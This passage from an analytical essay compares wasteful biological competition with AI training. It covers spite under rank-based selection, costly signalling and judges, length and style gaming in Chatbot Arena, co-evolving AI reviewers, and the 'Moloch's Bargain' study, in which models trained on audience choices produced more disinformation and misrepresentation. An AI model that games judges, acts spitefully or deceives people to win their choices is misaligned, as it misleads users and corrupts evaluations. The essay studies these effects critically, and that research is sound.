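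Harm that doesn't lower the agent's own payoff is an exception to this pattern. Neill gives an example with two strategies in which an agent gets 2 if its opponent uses the harsher strategy and 3 if its opponent uses the other, whatever the agent itself does. Neither strategy would have an advantage in an infinite population, but in any finite population harsh agents come out slightly ahead, because they meet one fewer harsh opponent than the others do. In a large population, the advantage is so small that luck could easily outweigh it.

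A large population no longer protects agents at all if the algorithm compares the two players of each match with each other. Morgan and Steiglitz model an infinite population in which the player that did worse in a match may switch to the strategy of the player that did better. In a hawk-dove game with a resource worth 1 and a fight that costs 2, ordinary selection leads to a population of half hawks and half doves, each earning 0.25 on average. Under selection by match, a hawk beats every dove it meets, so hawks take over completely and each earns −0.5. The damage hawks do to one another doesn't affect the outcome, because copying either of two hawks produces another hawk.

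A small amount of this kind of selection can be enough to eliminate doves. Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 agents with a resource worth 0.4 and a fight costing 0.6, and varied how much weight selection put on the match itself rather than on average earnings. With no weight on the match, 667 agents were hawks at the end. A weight of 10% raised that to 815, and a weight of 20% left no doves.

They expected the weight to be small in nature, where an animal's survival depends on much more than one encounter. In AI training, the developer sets it by writing the selection rule. For pairwise Tullock contests with a prize of 100, theory gives the following results:

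| What determines whether an agent survives or changes | Spending per agent | Profit per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earnings only | 25 | 25 |
| Average earnings compared with 29 others | 26 | 24 |
| Average earnings compared with 3 others | 33 | 17 |
| Earnings compared with its opponent's in each match | 50 | 0 |

### The ranking step in training

Self-play with reinforcement learning belongs in the first row if effort reduces the reward. The algorithm copies the learner to make its next opponent, but the new copy replaces the old one whether or not it earned more reward.

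Population-based training ranks agents, but ranking alone doesn't make spite advantageous. In the original 2017 experiments, agents worked alone and couldn't lower one another's scores. Spite helps an agent only if it can lower the scores of the agents it is ranked against.

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents met both requirements, but their game was zero-sum, so hindering an opponent was the same as helping oneself. Leininger points out that maximising one's own payoff in such games is the same as maximising one's lead. An agent that kept its opponents from scoring was just playing well, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether ranking makes agents spiteful.

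Ranking in that system also selected the agents' goals, because an agent that lost the comparison copied the winner's internal rewards as well as its policy. If those rewards had included one for an event that was bad for the other team, and that reward had led to more wins, it would have spread.

The same design could have a different result in a game where both sides can lose. If agents play the Tullock contest for a prize of 100, and their internal rewards include a bonus of s for every point the rival loses, two agents with the same bonus each spend 25(1 + s). If the algorithm copies whichever agent earned more in a match, an agent with a slightly larger bonus than its rival has the advantage until s reaches 1. At that point, both spend 50 and earn nothing. Reinforcement learning would not correct this, because it would train each agent to pursue the spiteful reward.

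If the ranking acted only on behaviour, reinforcement learning and ranking would push spending in opposite directions. Between rankings, reinforcement learning would lower each agent's spending towards 25, and each ranking would favour the agents whose spending had stayed higher. The level at which spending settled would depend on how often the algorithm ranked the agents and how fast they learned. Overdissipation is least likely under these conditions, because an agent that is losing 25 per match can learn to spend less.

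The theory of overdissipation assumes that contestants imitate whoever did best. In *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, Sano (2009) considers this implausible for people because it can leave them worse off than acting in their own interest. A person who keeps losing money can stop imitating, but an agent in population-based training can't, because the algorithm does the copying. Sano's objection therefore has less force there, unless the agent also learns from its own earnings.

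Luck also limits the effect of ranking. In a population of 30 agents that meet in pairs, taking a point from a rival is worth only a twenty-ninth as much as gaining one. Chance could easily hide such a small advantage over ten episodes, the number the 2017 algorithm used.

### From spiteful behaviour to spiteful goals

An agent can learn to overspend without wanting to harm anyone. It may spend 50 out of habit, and only in contests like the ones it trained on. A lasting preference for harming others would be more serious, since it could affect what the agent does in unfamiliar situations.

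Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, who research the risk of destructive conflict between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, call such a preference "spite". *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes four ways training could produce spite.

Spite can work as a commitment. If other agents believe that an agent will fight however much it loses, they may give in to its demands. This works well in the hawk-dove game, where the best reply to an agent that is sure to play hawk is to play dove. It doesn't work in a Tullock contest between equals. Suppose one agent values each point its rival loses as much as a point of its own, and the rival knows this. The spiteful agent then spends 44, and the rival cuts its spending from 25 to 22. The spiteful agent earns 22, less than the 25 it would have earned without spite, while the rival earns only 11. Spite helps the agent in this contest only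 if selection compares its score with its rival's.

That fits the result in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (2008), which models the evolution of preferences rather than spending levels. Preferences that put a negative value on a rival's payoff evolve in populations of any size, provided that their evolution depends on behaviour in two-player contests. In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) prove that when both contestants have such preferences, this can only lower their actual payoffs. A spiteful preference could therefore itself be a wasteful positional trait.

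Training could also reward harm directly. If the algorithm keeps only the agent with the highest score, lowering every other agent's score helps an agent survive as much as raising its own, and it might come to value the harm itself. The contest models are most relevant to this route. They show when harmful behaviour would be advantageous, but not that a network trained on it would acquire a general preference for harming others.

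The remaining routes don't require AI agents to compete. An agent trained to imitate people might learn from someone who often retaliates without gaining anything. A useful disposition might also generalise badly, as may have happened with human revenge. Revenge deters attackers, but people sometimes take it in ways that make little sense as deterrence. Macé and colleagues give an example of how training could fail to prevent this. If agents learn to cooperate because each would punish any defection harshly and forever, nobody defects, so the punishment never happens and training never corrects its harshness.

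Macé and colleagues offer these routes as possibilities and report no experiments on them. They also acknowledge that spite is hard to test for, because a well-behaved agent should sometimes punish others. An agent that accepts a loss to punish a cheat may be deterring future cheating, which would benefit the whole group. Stronger evidence of spite would be an agent that still accepts a loss to harm others when it won't meet them again, nobody is watching and its own rank doesn't depend on theirs.

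Whether selection favours spite also depends on the game. In *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, Karev (2024) modelled competition between populations with different degrees of spite in several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The population with no spite won in one version, the most spiteful population won in another, and no single degree of spite took over in a third. Part of the difference comes from the model's measure of success, which is an agent's own payoff minus some fraction of its rival's. In the version where spite won, mutual defection gave both players negative payoffs, and subtracting a rival's negative payoff raises an agent's score. Karev's results are therefore better evidence that the outcome varies between games than a guide to which real games would produce spite.

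Language models can also stay cooperative under relative selection, as the Claude populations did in the 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes. In each round, an agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. Only the half of each generation that finished with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

Spite gave agents little advantage in this game, though. Each generation had 12 agents, so one that gave away 1 unit raised the average of the other 11 by only about 0.18. Ranking therefore increased the disadvantage of giving by roughly a fifth, compared with counting only an agent's own resources. Agents could also see how a recipient had treated others, so a generous agent could earn the gift back later.

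The way new strategies arose probably mattered too. Selection can only choose between strategies that some agent has tried, and here a spiteful strategy could appear only if a language model wrote one. Population-based training randomly changes an agent's settings, so it could produce such a strategy without a language model writing it.

In one version of the experiment, agents could also spend their own resources to reduce another agent's, which is the kind of action Hamilton asked about. The Claude populations ended up with more resources with this option, so they seem to have used it mainly to discourage selfishness. The GPT-4o and Gemini populations did not benefit from it. Vallinder and Hughes selected every population by rank, so we can't tell from their results how the same models would have behaved if survival had depended on an agent's own score.

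## Costly signals and the judges that reward them

In the contests described so far, effort wins the prize directly. A peacock's tail works indirectly, because its value depends on the peahen's taste.

Biologists have two main explanations for such costly ornaments. Ronald Fisher's explanation works even if the peahen learns nothing about the male from his tail. Amotz Zahavi argued that the tail is a signal, a visible action taken to change what an observer believes about the one who takes it, and that its cost makes it believable.

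### Fisher's runaway process

Suppose some peahens prefer long tails, for whatever reason, and chicks partly inherit both tail length and the preference. A peahen with the preference tends to mate with a long-tailed male. Their sons tend to have long tails, their daughters tend to prefer them, and chicks of both sexes carry genes for both. When long-tailed males then father more chicks, they spread the preference too. As more peahens prefer long tails, having one becomes a bigger advantage, which spreads both traits further. Fisher predicted that the tail and the preference could grow together, faster and faster.

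If most peahens prefer long tails, a peahen does better to share that preference. The sons of a short-tailed male will struggle to find mates, so choosing him would leave her with fewer grandchildren.

Fisher made this argument only in words. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, credit Russell Lande with the first model to confirm that runaway was possible, in 1981. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, restate Lande's condition for it. In simpler symbols, runaway happens if

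(B/G) × b > c

G is the genetic variance in tail length, or how much males' tails differ in length for genetic reasons. B is the genetic covariance between tail length and preference, or how strongly genes for one go with genes for the other. B/G is how much the average preference rises when the average tail grows by one unit. Each unit of preference adds b to the mating advantage of a longer tail, and each unit of tail length adds c to the pressure against a longer tail from predators and other disadvantages.

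For example, let b be 0.2 and c be 0.1. If B/G is 0.6, another centimetre of tail raises the mating advantage by 0.12 and the opposing pressure by only 0.10. The net push towards longer tails grows, so tails lengthen faster. If B/G is 0.4, the advantage rises by only 0.08, so the net push weakens until tails settle at the length where the advantage and the opposing pressure balance.

Mead and Arnold think that settling may be more common in nature than runaway, because runaway needs more extreme genetic values. Choosing a mate can also take up a female's time or put her in danger, and in some models this leaves no ornament. Later models allow runaway even when choosing has these disadvantages.

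An ornament that spreads this way and has no use outside courtship is a clear case of a wasteful positional trait.

Moore and colleagues show that fights between males can lead to runaway even without female choice. In their model, males with bigger horns tend to have bigger bodies, rivals are less aggressive towards males with bigger horns, and an aggressive opponent does more harm if he is large. Both traits settled when the covariance between horn size and body size was 0.4, but ran away together when it was 0.8. This kind of runaway needs horns to be an honest signal of fighting ability, whereas Fisher's process can exaggerate a feature that reveals nothing.

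### The handicap principle

Zahavi proposed in 1975 that females choose males with certain ornaments because those ornaments make survival harder. A male that survives with a huge tail must be strong, since a weak male couldn't survive with the same one. Many biologists doubted this until Alan Grafen published a mathematical version in 1990. Its central requirement is that a given signal reduces a weak male's chance of survival more than a strong male's.

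Suppose a peacock's fitness rises by 10 if peahens take him for a strong male, and growing a long tail lowers it by 6 if he is strong and by 12 if he is weak. A strong male then gains 4 by growing a long tail, while a weak male would lose 2. Only strong males grow long tails, so peahens are right to treat a long tail as a sign of strength.

The example also shows a weakness in Zahavi's reasoning. If the tail cost a strong male nothing and a weak male 12, it would be just as trustworthy, but only strong males would grow it and they would bear no cost. In the 1990s, biologists including Peter Hurd and Szabolcs Számadó showed that honesty depends on the cost a cheat would face, so honest signallers may bear little or no cost at equilibrium. Reliability is therefore not evidence of waste, and a costly signal may still be unreliable.

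Honest signals that use no resources are easy to arrange when males are either strong or weak. If strength varies continuously, every male has slightly weaker rivals who could send his signal using only slightly more resources than he needs. He has to put enough resources into the signal to make copying him unattractive.

### The waste ratio

Frankel and Kartik calculate how much agents in this position spend. Each agent has a quality θ that only it knows. It chooses a visible action *a*, from which an observer infers a quality *q*. The agent's payoff is

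s·q^β − D(a)·θ^(−σ)

The first term is the benefit of the observer's opinion, where *s* is the stakes. The second is the cost of the signal, where D(a) is the difficulty of the action. The benefit elasticity, β, is the approximate percentage by which the benefit rises when the observer thinks the agent is 1% better. The strain elasticity, σ, is the approximate percentage by which the cost of any given signal falls when the agent actually is 1% better.

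In the equilibrium studied, agents of different quality choose different actions, so the observer infers each agent's quality correctly. An agent of quality zero doesn't signal. The waste ratio is the share of the benefit from being recognised as better that agents spend on signalling.

The proof compares an agent with those it could imitate. Let K(t) be the difficulty of the action that an agent of quality *t* chooses. An agent of quality θ that copied this action would get

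s·t^β − K(t)·θ^(−σ)

In equilibrium it can't do better than its own action, so at t = θ a small change in *t* must add as much cost as benefit:

s·β·θ^(β−1) = K′(θ)·θ^(−σ)

Solving for K′(θ) gives s·β·θ^(β+σ−1). Adding this up from quality zero, where K is zero, gives

K(θ) = s · β/(β + σ) · θ^(β+σ)

The agent's cost is K(θ)·θ^(−σ), which equals β/(β + σ) times its benefit of s·θ^β. The waste ratio is therefore

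W = β/(β + σ)

In the textbook case, β and σ are both 1, and every agent spends half its benefit on its signal. With stakes of 100, an agent of quality 1 spends 50 to obtain a benefit of 100, and an agent of quality 0.5 spends 25 to obtain 50. If the weaker agent copied the stronger one's signal, it would have to spend 100, twice what the stronger agent spends, which would cancel its entire benefit.

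If σ were 9 instead of 1, the waste would be only 10%. Honest signalling wastes little when quality makes a large difference to the resources needed to produce the signal, which fits the objection to Zahavi.

Making the signal harder to produce does not change the ratio. Suppose a university doubles the work needed for each extra mark in its entrance exam. Candidates get lower marks but work just as hard, because each still has to do enough to put off slightly weaker candidates. The proof determines how much difficulty each agent takes on, but not which action produces it. In a Tullock contest, by contrast, players do lose a smaller share of the prize when difficulty rises more steeply with effort.

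Lower stakes reduce the amount lost but not the share of the benefit lost. If *s* falls from 100 to 50, the agent of quality 1 spends 25 instead of 50, but its benefit also falls from 100 to 50. Both results depend on the cost being a difficulty multiplied by a factor for quality. With other cost functions, the share can rise or fall with the stakes.

#### Signalling tournaments

Competition for a prize makes rewards rise more steeply with quality. Suppose N agents have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a judge gives one prize to the agent that seems best. An agent of quality θ beats one rival with probability θ and all N − 1 rivals with probability θ^(N−1), so β is N − 1. If σ is 1, the waste ratio is (N − 1)/N, the same as the dissipation in a Tullock contest, so two agents waste half the benefit and ten waste 90%. If σ is 3, ten agents waste 75%.

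Extra prizes reduce the waste. With three agents and σ = 1, each agent loses two thirds of its benefit when there is one prize, but an agent of the highest possible quality loses only one third when there are two. Frankel and Kartik prove that adding agents or removing prizes always increases the share of the benefit that agents lose. If the agents differ only in quality, this share approaches 100% as their number grows.

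Signalling can reveal information worth more than the resources it uses up. In Frankel and Kartik's example, firms invest more in better workers, so they benefit from knowing who those workers are. When β and σ are both 2, signalling uses up half of that benefit, but it is still better than treating all workers as average if the standard deviation of their quality is larger than the mean. A judge who could learn the same thing without the signal would avoid the whole loss.

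### What an AI version would need

An AI counterpart needs a judge that rewards some visible feature of what agents produce. The judge could be a person, another language model, or a reward model (a network trained to predict people's choices). Runaway also requires the judge to learn from the winners. For example, developers might retrain it on answers that won earlier comparisons, and it could come to favour whatever those answers had in common.

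Runaway doesn't require genes. *Runaway Sexual Selection without Genetic Correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) argues that flexible mate choice, in which females adjust to their social surroundings, can start and strengthen Fisher's process. By analogy with Lande's condition, a feature would grow faster and faster if each increase strengthened the judge's preference for it by enough to outweigh the added disadvantage. A judge that never changes can't cause runaway, although agents can still learn to exploit its preferences.

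To work as a handicap, a feature must instead be harder for weaker agents to produce. Correct solutions to difficult problems meet this requirement, but long answers mostly don't, since a weak language model can write a thousand words as easily as a strong one. For length, σ is therefore close to zero, and the waste is close to 100% by Frankel and Kartik's formula. If σ were exactly zero, length couldn't separate good agents from bad ones.

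Multi-agent reinforcement learning can test the formula directly. Researchers could give each agent a private quality θ between 0 and 1, reward it with 100 times a judge's estimate of θ, and subtract a penalty of a/θ for a visible action of size *a*. If the judge learns to estimate accurately, agents should lose half of their reward to the penalty. Without the penalty, all agents should choose the largest action allowed, and the judge could not infer their quality from it.

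### Length and formatting in chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena, a ranking run by LMArena, is the most public competition among AI systems for a judge's approval. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Voters can see at once that an answer is long and neatly laid out, but finding its errors takes work. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When accuracy was scored separately, the ratings given by language models improved, but those given by crowdworkers did not change significantly.

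Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds style to the equation that predicts who wins. For length alone, the log-odds that model A beats model B are

A's score − B's score + γ × (A's length − B's length)/(A's length + B's length)

The votes determine both the models' scores and γ, the effect of length. Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' total length makes 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers are short. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 differ by only 0.02. Li and colleagues also included the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

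Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

The extra length in these results may still have been useful. Li and colleagues point out that explaining each step can make an answer both longer and better, in which case style control removes some real quality from the score. They propose randomized trials to separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

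The equation also assumes that length is purely positional. If both answers double in length, the last term stays the same, so neither model gains votes, but generating the answers takes about twice as much computation. Head-to-head votes show which of two answers people prefer, but can't show whether people would have been happier if both had been shorter.

#### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of its new model Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking, where it reached second place. This version was different from the one Meta had released to the public. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted and often contained emoticons. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference"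 (quoted in Willison 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its policies.

With style control on, the entry dropped from second place to fifth. The standard version later ranked 32nd. If both versions had the same underlying ability, style control removed only a small part of the advantage from tuning for voters. But the versions may have differed in more than style, and The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal, so a small difference in votes could move a model many places.

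The original style control ignored tone and emoticons, which may have left a gap. LMArena later extended it to cover the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, as *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains. Scale AI's competing ranking corrects for length, formatting and loading time, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Such corrections work against runaway because they make a feature less valuable once models have learned to use it. They also give developers a reason to look for features not yet corrected for.

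Developers can find such features by trial and error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. A company that tests many versions and releases the favourite selects for voters' taste, even if it never trains on their votes. It also selects for luck, because if 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would on average be about two standard deviations too high.

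Voters also reward ability. The economist El Hadi Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% for coding. The rest isn't necessarily due to style, since users also care about things like speed and price.

Length and formatting can therefore win votes, which is a private gain for the developer. The rankings are much weaker evidence on the other two tests, because none of these studies measures what everyone loses when all models write more, or how much of the extra text is useful to readers.

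### Judges that evolve with the agents

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), AI agents evolve alongside the AI judges that score them, whereas voters' tastes don't come from the chatbots they vote for. The aim was to avoid the limits of a fixed test, which Iacob describes in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* as "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past".

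The system searches through many versions of a workspace, which might contain the code and instructions for an agent that writes scientific papers, an agent that reviews them, and an agent that edits the workspace. Each new workspace is an edited copy of an earlier one, and the search favours lineages whose members score well. A workspace therefore inherits its writer and reviewer together, much as a chick inherits genes for both its tail and its preference in mates.

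One reviewer scores all the writers for a set period, and a challenger can replace it only by doing better on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers. If the system instead took its next reviewer from the workspace with the most successful writer, it would closely resemble Fisher's process. The anchor for papers is 100 human-written papers, half accepted and half rejected. For mathematical proofs it is a set of human grades, and for software it is code changes that people accepted or rejected, or that passed or failed tests. After a replacement, the system deletes the old reviewer's scores.

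Some runs penalized reviewers for being easily impressed. These runs tested later candidate reviewers on the papers that the replaced reviewer had accepted, and a quarter of a candidate's score depended on how many of those papers it rejected. Accepted papers therefore influenced the next reviewer in the opposite direction to Fisher's process, in which winners strengthen the preference that selected them.

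#### What the experiments measured

One experiment kept the same reviewer throughout. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers, so it could no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones. It also judged only 78% of the anchor papers correctly, compared with 95% for the reviewer from the full system. Agents had learned to satisfy the fixed reviewer, but no other judge scored their papers, so the result doesn't show whether the papers had got better, worse or only more persuasive.

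A reviewer that evolved without the penalty accepted 45% of human papers and between 64% and 86% of AI-written ones. With the penalty, the selected reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of papers by the AI writers that evolved alongside it. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer. Similar acceptance rates are fair only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human papers, which is unknown because no human reviewers read the AI-written ones.

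Writers that evolved alongside their reviewers also did better with other judges. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 39% of their papers, against 22% for a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer at a similar cost. All four reviewers accepted a larger share, though the strictest accepted only 2% rather than 1%. This suggests the writers had learned something beyond the quirks of a single judge, but AI reviewers may share preferences.

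Length seems to explain little of the gain. The panel accepted 41% of the best writer's papers, but one of that writer's ancestors had already reached 39% before an edit raised the target length. Iacob and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of length or any other stylistic feature, and they measured the cost of the search, not of persuasion, so their results can't provide a waste ratio.

The results for mathematical proofs depended more on the judge. The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 from three AI graders, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Excluding scores from the grader that had evolved alongside the prover, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the prover's proofs, while the other two gave them to 40% and 45%. The prover may have adapted to what its grader rewarded, or the grader may have recognised good proofs that the others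 missed, since it agreed with human grades more often. With only 20 problems, the difference could also be due to chance.

Coding provides a firmer measure because tests show whether software works. The co-evolved coder passed 82% of 28 new tasks and the comparison coder passed 75%, a difference of two tasks. The evolving judge may have contributed little to this result, because the winning coder appeared before the last reviewer took over, and every earlier reviewer accepted more than 80% of the code that failed its tests.

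Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor would let the judges drift, and that a good one confines them to the standards of the people who labelled it. They tried removing judge replacement, the penalty and the deletion of old scores, but never let judges replace one another without an anchor, so their experiments don't show whether the judges' taste would run away without one.

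## Language models trained to win customers, voters and readers

Customers usually can't check an advertisement's claims before they buy. A language model can write a false claim as easily as a true one, so a claim can't reliably signal a good product, but a false one may still win the sale. Training a model on customers' choices could therefore teach it to mislead them.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The title alludes to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone into giving up something they value.

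The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. In each prompt, El and Zou gave the model the facts (a product description, a biography or an article) and instructed it to stay faithful to them. For each task, they used 1,024 sets of facts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The audience was 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from short biographies. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each read two messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and had to choose one.

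### How the models learned from the audience

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same facts and the audience votes. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the winning message, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the loser. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages, since those thoughts may reveal which parts of a pitch worked. It minimises

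−log P(winning message | facts) − λ Σᵢ log P(thoughts of person *i* | facts, both messages)

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, the sum covers all 20 people, and λ sets how much their thoughts count. El and Zou set λ to 1. Setting it to 0 would give rejection fine-tuning.

Both methods resemble a single round of self-play. The two competing messages come from the same model, which goes through the training data once and never trains against a rival that has already learned from the audience.

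GPT-4o then checked the test messages for five kinds of harm, using a yes-or-no question, which El and Zou call a probe, for each. The disinformation probe looks only for numbers or other quantitative claims that aren't in the prompt, so it misses false claims without numbers and counts added numbers that happen to be true. The misrepresentation probe uses the wording of US consumer protection law. Taken literally, the question is whether a pitch recommends or excuses unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as whether it contradicts the product description. El and Zou compared each probe with human labels on 20 messages and found good agreement, except that the probe for encouraging unsafe behaviour missed 4 of the 10 cases people had identified.

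### Gains and harms, model by model

The first table shows how many percentage points above 50% each version's share of the audience's choices was. A value of 6.3 means the version won 56.3% of the choices.

| Task | Model | Rejection fine-tuning against untrained | Text feedback against untrained | Text feedback against rejection fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
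| Sales | Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

The second shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each harm, with the change relative to the untrained model in brackets.

| Harm | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
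|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
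| Populist language in elections | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |

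Some of the large relative increases come from very few messages. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation is a change from about 9 pitches to 15 out of 1,024, which chance could easily produce. Its rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49 with text feedback, is too large to be likely by chance. One of those posts, about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the number of deaths as 80, while the article reported at least 78.

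Llama's social media posts with added numbers instead fell from about 80 to 57, although its posts still won more votes than before. Text feedback brought the two models' rates close together, at 4.8% and 5.5%, so this audience may have liked a moderate amount of added detail. Both training methods increased the harm in the other nine combinations of model and harm. That consistency is better evidence of a general effect than most of the individual increases.

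The effect was weaker with a different simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with an age, sex, education level, income and type of area, the trained models won by similar or larger margins. Misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18%, and populist language by an average of 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three cases.

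#### The figures in the abstract

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3% and its misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation by 14.0% and its sales by 5.9 points.

For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, but both harms come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4 points. Llama's gain came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric, so the abstract's pairing understates the disinformation and overstates the populism. Only the social media figures all describe the same model and method, Qwen with text feedback. El and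 Zou kept the same figures in the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The abstract also reports the gains in percentage points but the harms as relative increases. Qwen's share of likes rose by 7.5 percentage points and its rate of disinformation by 3.1 points. El and Zou's description of the harms as disproportionate to the gains depends on measuring the two differently.

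### Whether deception won the votes

Llama with text feedback gained 5.9 points in sales, while the share of its pitches with a misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points. Even if each extra misrepresentation had turned a certain loss into a win, misrepresentation would account for only 0.3 points of the gain. By the same calculation, it accounts for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained with its social media posts. Most of the advantage in both cases must have come from something else, such as better writing or exaggeration too mild for the probes to detect. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers.

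Mild exaggeration could be important. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI models instructed to promote sponsored books embellished their descriptions of those books more often than their descriptions of other books, by 43 percentage points. For outright fabrication, the difference was only 3 points. One of El and Zou's examples is a sales pitch for a Garmin watch case. The untrained model didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it mentioned soft silicone, which isn't in the product description. The phrase "high-quality materials" might win a sale without being clearly false.

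*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether false claims persuade people. In its experiments, which involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models argued for positions on political issues. In one experiment, the models wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For two Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

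But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. The most persuasive models and prompts were the ones that produced the most factual claims, true or false. Their inaccuracy was therefore probably a by-product of making more claims. If so, a seller's model could learn to be just as persuasive without false claims, and deception would fail the private-gain test.

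El and Zou also showed people 49 pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 participants. The trained model won 520 of them, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% it won in the simulation. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them, so the reported p-value of 0.0002 somewhat overstates the evidence. The survey confirms that the gain in sales carries over to people, but doesn't test whether false claims caused it.

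### Whether the advantage cancels when both sides train

Training as a whole passes the private-gain test in most of these cases. For example, after training with text feedback, Llama's campaign statements won about 55% of the vote against the untrained model's. A candidate who uses the trained model therefore gains about 5 points if the rival doesn't use it, and avoids losing about 5 points if the rival does. The main exception is Qwen's sales pitches, which gained almost nothing from training.

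Vote shares, like scores in a zero-sum game, can't show a loss shared by all competitors, so any such loss has to be measured another way. The sellers' costs are small, because training one model for one task took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor. Fines or a loss of customers' trust in all sellers could cost much more, but the simulation included neither.

A false claim mainly hurts the customer who buys the watch case expecting silicone. Deceptive marketing is therefore more like pollution than like a peacock's tail, which burdens the peacock. El and Zou also compare it to a market failure in which the public bears costs that companies don't pay.

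They didn't test whether the training made the models better at anything else. If it taught the models to write clearer product descriptions, for example, customers would benefit, and that part of the training would fail the no-outside-use test.

The matches between the two trained versions come closest to showing what happens when both sides train. Averaged over Qwen and Llama, each trained version beat the untrained model by 3.2 to 5.0 points. The version trained with text feedback beat the one trained with rejection fine-tuning by only 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. Most of the advantage therefore disappeared when the rival had trained too.

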